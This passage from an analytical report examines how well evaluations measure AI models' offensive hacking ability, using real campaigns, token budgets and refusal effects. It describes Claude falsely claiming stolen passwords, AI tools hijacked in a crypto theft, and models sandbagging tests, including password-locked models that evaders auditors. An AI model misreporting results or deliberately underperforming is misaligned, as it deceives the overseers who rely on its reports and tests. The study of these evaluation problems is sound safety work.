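The percentage also depends on whether one counts time or decisions. Anthropic gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore did between about 1% and 14% of the work by time, but they made all the decisions to go ahead at the main stages.

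A more useful figure would be how often the operators rejected or changed what Claude proposed. If they approved every plan unchanged, Claude could probably have continued alone, but if they rejected half of the plans, they were supplying judgment that Claude lacked. Anthropic could estimate this rate from its logs and publish it without revealing how the attacks worked.

Claude often exaggerated its success, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They already had an automatic check for exploits, which waited for the attacked machine to contact a system they controlled, much as Heelan's test did. A program can test a password just as easily. But it can't run a test to find out whether a document is a valuable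 secret, because that depends on what other people already know.

The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports critics' complaint that Anthropic's account lacked the detail experts needed to confirm it, and adds that many people thought the technology too unwieldy for automated attacks. Events in 2026 have answered the second objection but not the first. Anthropic did not name the victims, and it could see what the attackers did with Claude but not what they did with other models. The number of successes is also a poor measure of Claude's limits, because Anthropic spent ten days banning the attackers' accounts as it found them, and some of the 30 attacks may have failed only because the attackers lost access.

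*Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the campaign as unrepresentative. It gives the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as a more typical example. A single operator directed every stage of that breach, but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster. Because the operator used models from two companies, neither company's logs would have contained the whole operation.

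### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attackers used AI agents designed for penetration tests, in which organizations have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses. They ran the agents on cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. Some victims lost services and others had their systems breached.

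The NCSC said that none of the vulnerabilities was new and that the tools were common. Attackers had become faster and more persistent, at low cost. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, many of the weaknesses came from years of neglect, such as passwords that an agent could guess from a list, rather than from published flaws that someone had failed to fix.

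The FBI gave a similar warning on December 5 about campaigns around the world since at least October. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the attackers' tools automated every step from the first scan to the theft of data. They combined small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges. The FBI did not name any victims, and Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it did not name any suspects either.

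ARTEX, the open-source tool in the FBI's example, was also the subject of an earlier FBI advisory on November 13. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, a figure that counts attempts, not breaches. Amazon's decoy computers captured the working memory of ARTEX agents, including descriptions of what they had done, but Amazon could not verify the results they claimed. An agent's own list of victims is weak evidence because agents can invent successes, as Claude did in 2025.

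One campaign is an exception to the NCSC's description. It began on September 8 and targeted universities in East Asia, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). An attacker whom Amazon links to China gave AI agents a list of network addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, another open-source tool. At one university, they spent about 16 hours on a poorly protected database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, without success. They then found a previously unknown flaw in an application for analyzing medical images. They went from studying the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes, and gained full control in a later session.

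Both accounts can be true, since the NCSC was describing attacks reported to it in Britain. But in the university attack, AI agents found and used a zero-day with no person suggesting what to try. The human operator stepped in for one session to direct the agents to a second university that ran the same application.

Amazon knew about the failed attempts because the attacker had left Cairn's records open on the internet. Other security companies have learned attackers' success rates the same way. NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels, and the largest group behind them had run over 1,100 attack projects. About one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. Palo Alto Networks found that a different group had breached 10 of 25 targets. The groups attacked different kinds of organizations and may have set goals of different difficulty,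 so the gap between 10% and 40% doesn't show that one used a better model. The 23-hour average is also a useful correction to the FBI's report that some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours, because that report describes the fastest cases.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, but its announcement did not establish how the hackers got in, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a provocation.

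The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports Binance's first full account of the campaign, which lasted months. In June the hackers infected an engineer's computer through a doctored software download. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and tricked another employee into downloading a malicious coding exercise. On October 20 they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days later they started the theft using one of these machines, which had permission to install programs on Binance's systems.

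The hijacked AI tool is the only clearly new element in this account. Many of the other suspected North Korean attacks on Binance in 2026 also used fake interviews and malicious developer tools, according to The Block, and neither requires AI.

The hackers may have given the tool a goal and let it work out how to reach the other machines, which would be evidence of a model's hacking ability. Or the tool may simply have had permission to run commands on those machines, which would only show that Binance had given a program too much access. In that case, any program with the same permission would have worked. In Balassone and colleagues' experiments, attackers took over a conventional management program for the same purpose.

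Even with a complete account of the tool's actions, no single percentage would describe the AI's share of the theft. Suppose the theft took five steps, all of them necessary, and AI carried out one. AI then did one-fifth of the steps, perhaps one day's work out of several months, but the hackers would have stolen nothing without it. The same facts could support a claim that AI "caused" the theft or a claim that it played a minor part.

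### Novel, end-to-end and hardened

The attack condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. The table applies the condition's main terms to these cases.

| Case | "Novel" | "End-to-end" | "Hardened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Little sign of it | Nearly, with human approval at key points | Unknown, since the victims are unnamed |
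| Attacks reported by the NCSC | No | Unclear | Mostly not |
| University attack with Cairn | A new flaw, but no clear new strategy | From a list of addresses to control of a server | Probably not |
| Binance | One element | Yes, but mostly by people | Yes, in the sense that defenders were watching |

An attack can have a new flaw, a new technique or a new overall plan without having all three. The flaw in the medical application was new, but it belonged to a familiar class, and trying one service after another until something works is a very old plan. The espionage campaign Anthropic reported was even less novel, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The use of Binance's AI tool comes closest to a new strategy. But OpenAI's condition requires the model to devise the strategy, and people may have devised this one.

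The Binance theft also shows that novelty is a poor guide to harm. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves losses of roughly $3.5 billion, more than three times the $1 billion in OpenAI's framework for regulators. The hackers succeeded mainly by deceiving employees. A better reason to include novelty in a threshold is that defenders prepare for attacks they have seen before, so a stream of new ones could defeat many organizations at once. This supports treating novelty as one sign of a Critical model, but a model that made old attacks cheap enough could be as dangerous.

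Attacks that use old methods and take few resources are closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. They used commercial AI models and got in through weak passwords. AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team.

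The same attackers failed repeatedly against better defenses. They wrote in their notes that services were patched and that one victim's key systems were "well-protected", and they moved on to easier targets. This is evidence that they could not break hardened systems with the models they had in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about what a model could do if it persisted. Criminals who can choose among thousands of victims have little reason to spend a week on a difficult one, so their successes will mostly involve soft targets even when their models could defeat harder ones.

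Binance is different because it was actively defending itself. It says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, and it caught the June infection. People did much of the work that got past its defenses, including the fake recruitment, so the theft is weaker evidence of what AI can do against monitored targets than it would be if an AI agent had carried out all of it.

### Records that would show the model's share

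Full logs from the company that runs a model would show what the attackers asked for and what the model did, including its failures. They would not always show whether a request came from a person or a program, which is why Anthropic had to rely on timing. No company has logs if attackers run an open model on their own computers. If they go through a reseller, the model's provider may see one account that many customers share. The ARTEX agents stole other people's access keys to pay for their own use of AI models, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The provider's records would therefore have pointed to the victims' accounts.

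The attackers' own machines may have better records. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that coding agents leave logs of their instructions on the computers that run them, and that the company's researchers have collected many of these logs from attackers. But researchers mostly find the records of careless attackers. The attackers in both the FortiGate and university campaigns left their files open to the public. Skilled groups that protect their records are less likely to be represented, so the known cases may understate what the best attackers do with AI.

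The victim's forensic evidence shows what happened on its own systems and which defenses were on. Investigators can sometimes infer from it that an AI agent was involved. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an intruder on one of AWS's decoy servers that performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It read the description of a tool it had never seen and used the tool correctly within 348 milliseconds. AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar ones. It concluded with only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Even if this is right, the evidence covers less than 13 minutes and doesn't show who chose the target or what instructions the agent had.

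Provider logs and forensics together could show who did what, but not what would have happened without AI. Crime statistics don't show this either. CSIS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. If attackers used AI in 100 of 1,000 attacks one year and 189 of 1,000 the next, AI-enabled attacks would rise by 89% while the total number of attacks stayed the same.

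Investigators could better estimate the AI's share by rebuilding part of a victim's network and repeating the attack under different conditions. For Binance, they could give testers the same stolen computer with the AI tool switched off and see whether they still reached the other engineers' machines. For the university, they could run Cairn with an older model, or give human experts the same addresses and 24 hours. If an older model also broke in, the original success would be weak evidence of the newer model's advantage.

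### What a lawful test can reproduce

An examiner can't have a model break into real companies' computers without their permission, because that is a crime in most countries. A faithful copy of the Binance theft would also require deceiving employees with false job offers and taking real money. An attack through a supplier, like the one on the backup service, would need permission from the supplier and each of its customers.

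Authorized penetration tests come closest to a real attack. The owner of a network lets testers attack it and sets limits on the systems, methods and dates. In the most realistic tests, only a few managers know about the exercise, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. A model in such a test would face the real users, forgotten systems and live defenders that Zero Energy lacked. The owner could plant a flag in its best-protected database so the model could succeed without taking any real data.

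Companies already sell security tests run by AI agents. In the system that AWS describes, some agents try to exploit an application, others independently repeat the attempts to confirm them, and a language model rates the severity of each finding. The NCSC plans a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme to vet companies that imitate attackers, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Such services are meant to find an organization's weaknesses, not to measure a model, so their results may not show whether last year's model would have found the same problems.

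Authorized tests also cover fewer targets than criminal campaigns can. If a model succeeds against one organization in ten, a criminal who uses it to attack a thousand will break into about a hundred. An examiner with permission to test ten organizations would see no successes about 35% of the time. The organizations that agree may also be better defended than average, since a company that neglects its security is unlikely to volunteer.

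The need to keep the model under control also limits what tests can show. AISI's agents have already attacked real targets by mistake, so a responsible tester would watch a model closely on a working hospital or bank network and stop it before it caused damage. Each time someone stops the model or approves a risky step, the tester loses evidence of what the model would have done alone. Tests also usually last days or weeks, while the campaign against Binance ran from June to October.

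An examiner could measure what a new model adds by recruiting several dozen organizations and randomly assigning each one an attack by the new model, an older model or a human team. Each organization would face only one attacker, so it could not use what it learned from one attack to defend against another. Unlike a criminal campaign, this test would provide a success rate against real defenses and a comparison with attacks that did not use the new model.

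## What a failed attempt shows

Concluding that a model falls short of a threshold depends on the failure premise, which is that a model probably can't produce a working exploit if it didn't produce one in testing. How well this premise holds depends on how many attempts the model made, what resources it had, and whether it was really trying.

### The arithmetic of zero successes

If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will fail all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. An examiner who has seen n failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

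| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which would not be surprising even if it could solve a third of all such challenges. The 35% upper bound on its solve rate assumes that the seven were a random sample. Irregular chose them because it expected them to be the hardest, so the bound doesn't apply to hardened targets in general.

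A small success rate matters because an attacker may try far more often than an examiner did. If the true rate is 0.5%, an examiner who runs 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The examiner would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A Mythos Preview run in *ExploitBench* cost $204 on average, so 600 attempts would cost about $122,000 for a single flaw and about $5 million for all 41.

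Success rates this low do occur. Carlini and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. If "several hundred" means 400, the rate was 0.5%, and an examiner who had stopped at 100 would probably have concluded that the model couldn't exploit the flaws.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a target once is likely to misunderstand it again. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that the model always breaks into one target in 200 and never breaks into the other 199. In that case, 1,000 attempts on one of those 199 would all fail, while one attempt on each of 1,000 different targets would succeed about five times. The examiner should therefore test many targets as well as repeating attempts on each.

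The cost of the attempts also affects what their failure means. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 0.5% succeed, a success costs $2,000 on average, a fifth of what Google pays for a working exploit of a known V8 flaw. If every attempt has failed, the 3/n rule implies that the average cost per success is probably more than a third of what the examiner has spent. After 100 failures at $10 each, the examiner can be 95% confident only that a success costs more than about $340 on average, an amount many attackers could afford.

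### Attempts that end too soon

Evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, turns or hours, so a model that would have succeeded with more time scores zero, just like a model that would never have succeeded. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular tested the effect of these limits by raising their own, AISI to 50 million tokens and Irregular to 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

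Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rates AISI measured by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which implies a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as reaching 30%. An examiner can therefore raise a low score with relatively few extra tokens at first, but further gains of the same size soon require far more.

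A fixed token limit affects results most on the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions.

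In one case, a token limit fully explained a model's shortfall. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking problems but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

Even AISI's largest budgets may have been too small. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview's performance on its ranges was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. An earlier comparison of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had also found no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

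A model's remaining failures are better evidence of a real limit if an examiner measures success at several token budgets and finds that extra tokens have stopped helping. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers tested ten models this way on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

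A flat curve is still not proof. The researchers note that poor handling of a model's limited memory, or a cap on turns, can also flatten it. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model still solves new tasks when given more computing power. A company that reported failures only at such budgets would have a much stronger case that its model falls short of a threshold.

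### Tools and prompts

Some models fail with most of their budget unspent. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley concluded that running out of turns was unlikely to be the only reason the public models failed to get past V8's sandbox. The failed runs had widely varying numbers of turns left, and Mythos Preview often succeeded within the same 300-turn limit.

That is good evidence that the turn limit wasn't the cause, but a model with turns left may have stopped too early. Lee and Brumley had noticed some models doing this, so they also ran the test with automatic reminders. A model that went 50 turns without submitting anything was told to submit what it had. Once a model had used three-quarters of its turns, it was told to concentrate on the most advanced step it could still reach. A model that stopped early was asked to continue.

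The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, with which each model could control memory inside the sandbox.

| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |

The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the setup. Failed connections to the model may explain some of Gemini's decline, since they ended about three times as many of its runs early. Kimi K2.6 shows most clearly that a model can fail at something it is able to do. Without reminders, it never reached this step in three attempts at each of the 41 flaws.

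The reminders changed much less at the top of the scale. With them, no public model ran its own code, and Mythos Preview did so on 16 flaws instead of 18. Using Codex cut GPT-5.5's cost per run by about four-fifths, but the model reached the top of the scale on only one flaw. The gap between the public models and Mythos Preview was therefore too large for these changes in setup to explain, though a better setup might have been possible.

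Since no setup suits every model, an examiner who wants to rule out an ability should try several and count a success in any of them as showing the ability. An attacker would also try several and use whichever worked. The examiner also can't assume that a new model can do everything its predecessor could. AISI found that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

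### Refusals and broken tasks

A model may also fail because its developer trained it to refuse, and refusals can change a test's verdict. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. Astra's real ability could be anywhere between these two scores.

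Counting refusals as successes is a sensible precaution when a model could plausibly have answered. It would make little sense in an exploit test, where a model that refused to attack the hardest target would be credited with exploiting it. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses gives a clearer result, but the developer has to build that version and keep it secure.

A model may fail because the task is impossible. OpenAI dropped an older test of AI research ability partly because some of its problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. An examiner can guard against this by including tasks that somebody has already solved. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 18 of ExploitBench's flaws, so impossibility can't explain other models' failures on those 18. On FrontierCyber, a model may fail only because the target has no flaw to find.

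### Failing on purpose

A model can't fake a working exploit, but it can fake a failure, so a negative result depends partly on its motives.

OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without being reliably detected. Because Astra was following instructions, this doesn't show that it would underperform on its own. A model acting on its own would also have to recognize when it was being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

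Even a small chance of deliberate failure limits what an examiner can learn from more attempts. Suppose an examiner thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and runs a test that an able model would pass 95% of the time if it tried. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that an able model would fail on purpose, the chance falls only to about 13%. Even with a test that an able model would always pass if it tried, the chance would still be about 9%. Larger budgets and better tools can't reduce it further, because the only remaining doubt is whether the model failed on purpose.

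Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people can detect this kind of underperformance. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless but behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which were which. After spending 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

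The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It identified the underperforming model it had missed, but was still right about only two of the five, slightly worse than guessing. The experiment was small, and the first team had deliberately trained its models to deceive the second. A model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, for instance if it reasoned openly about hiding them, or harder if it adapted to the examiners' methods.

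### Training the ability out into the open

Taylor and colleagues were much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. When they trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models regained their full performance. Some of the harmless models also improved, which is why the method produced false positives. But an examiner who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become doesn't need to know whether it was hiding an ability or learned it from one example, because either way anyone who can train the model can get the ability with very little effort.

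The method may be harder to apply to hacking. Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear answers and took their demonstrations from a stronger model. To demonstrate an attack on a hardened browser correctly, examiners would need a working exploit for it, which they may not have if the model is more skilled than they are. They could train the model on easier exploits instead, but in the experiment, training a model on examples from tests where it had not been underperforming did not restore its performance on the others.

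Because a program can check whether an exploit works, developers can also let the model make many attempts and reward the ones that succeed, without knowing how to write an exploit themselves. A model that fails every time would earn no reward to learn from, though developers could reward partial progress using a scale like ExploitBench's. A model that fails on purpose might avoid making even partial progress. The training also makes the model better at hacking, so the developer has to protect it against theft and misuse.

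### More testers and wider margins

Independent testers are most useful for catching mistakes in the test setup. If two testers each see 100 failures under identical conditions, the upper bound on the success rate falls from about 3% to 1.5%, but one tester could get the same result with 200 attempts. A second tester who uses different tools, prompts and targets might find an ability that the first would have missed in any number of attempts. Adding testers helps less if the model fails deliberately, because they all test the same model.

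Outside testing also takes time, and developers often allow little. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and AISI couldn't complete all the tests it wanted to run on how well people could monitor the model, according to OpenAI. Each additional tester also needs access to a possibly dangerous model with reduced safeguards, which adds another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

A company can instead leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. For example, it could act when a model succeeds on 5% of the relevant tasks, because a larger budget might raise that figure to 30%. The drawback is that some models will get safeguards they don't need, and security researchers who use them for legitimate work will be refused more often.

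The right width for the margin is hard to know. Mythos Preview first succeeded on AISI's industrial range after AISI received a newer version of the same model, without a new release. A margin based on steady progress between releases would not have covered that jump. No fixed margin protects against a model that fails on purpose, because it can underperform by any amount.

### When a company can't rule the ability out

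The most cautious response is to treat a threshold as reached until the evidence rules it out, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. OpenAI does the same in biology. Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI classifies it as High in that area as a precaution, but notes that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

This policy protects against weak tests, because a company can't avoid the safeguards just by failing to find proof of danger. But if the model is harmless, precautions like Astra's paused work and constant monitoring are unnecessary. If companies apply the policy to every new model, people also can't use the label to tell which models are more dangerous.

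Safeguards can make later tests harder to interpret too. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and its adjusted scores rose sharply because refusals counted as successes. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training rather than greater ability.

The policy also leaves open what evidence is enough to rule out an ability. In the same assessment, OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, because Astra scored below the warning levels on all four of the new tests for that threshold. OpenAI ran three of those tests on a version of Astra trained to be helpful even with dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. But Astra could still have failed deliberately. To rule that out, OpenAI would need evidence that Astra was trying, such as scores that stayed low after further training on correct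 answers to similar questions.
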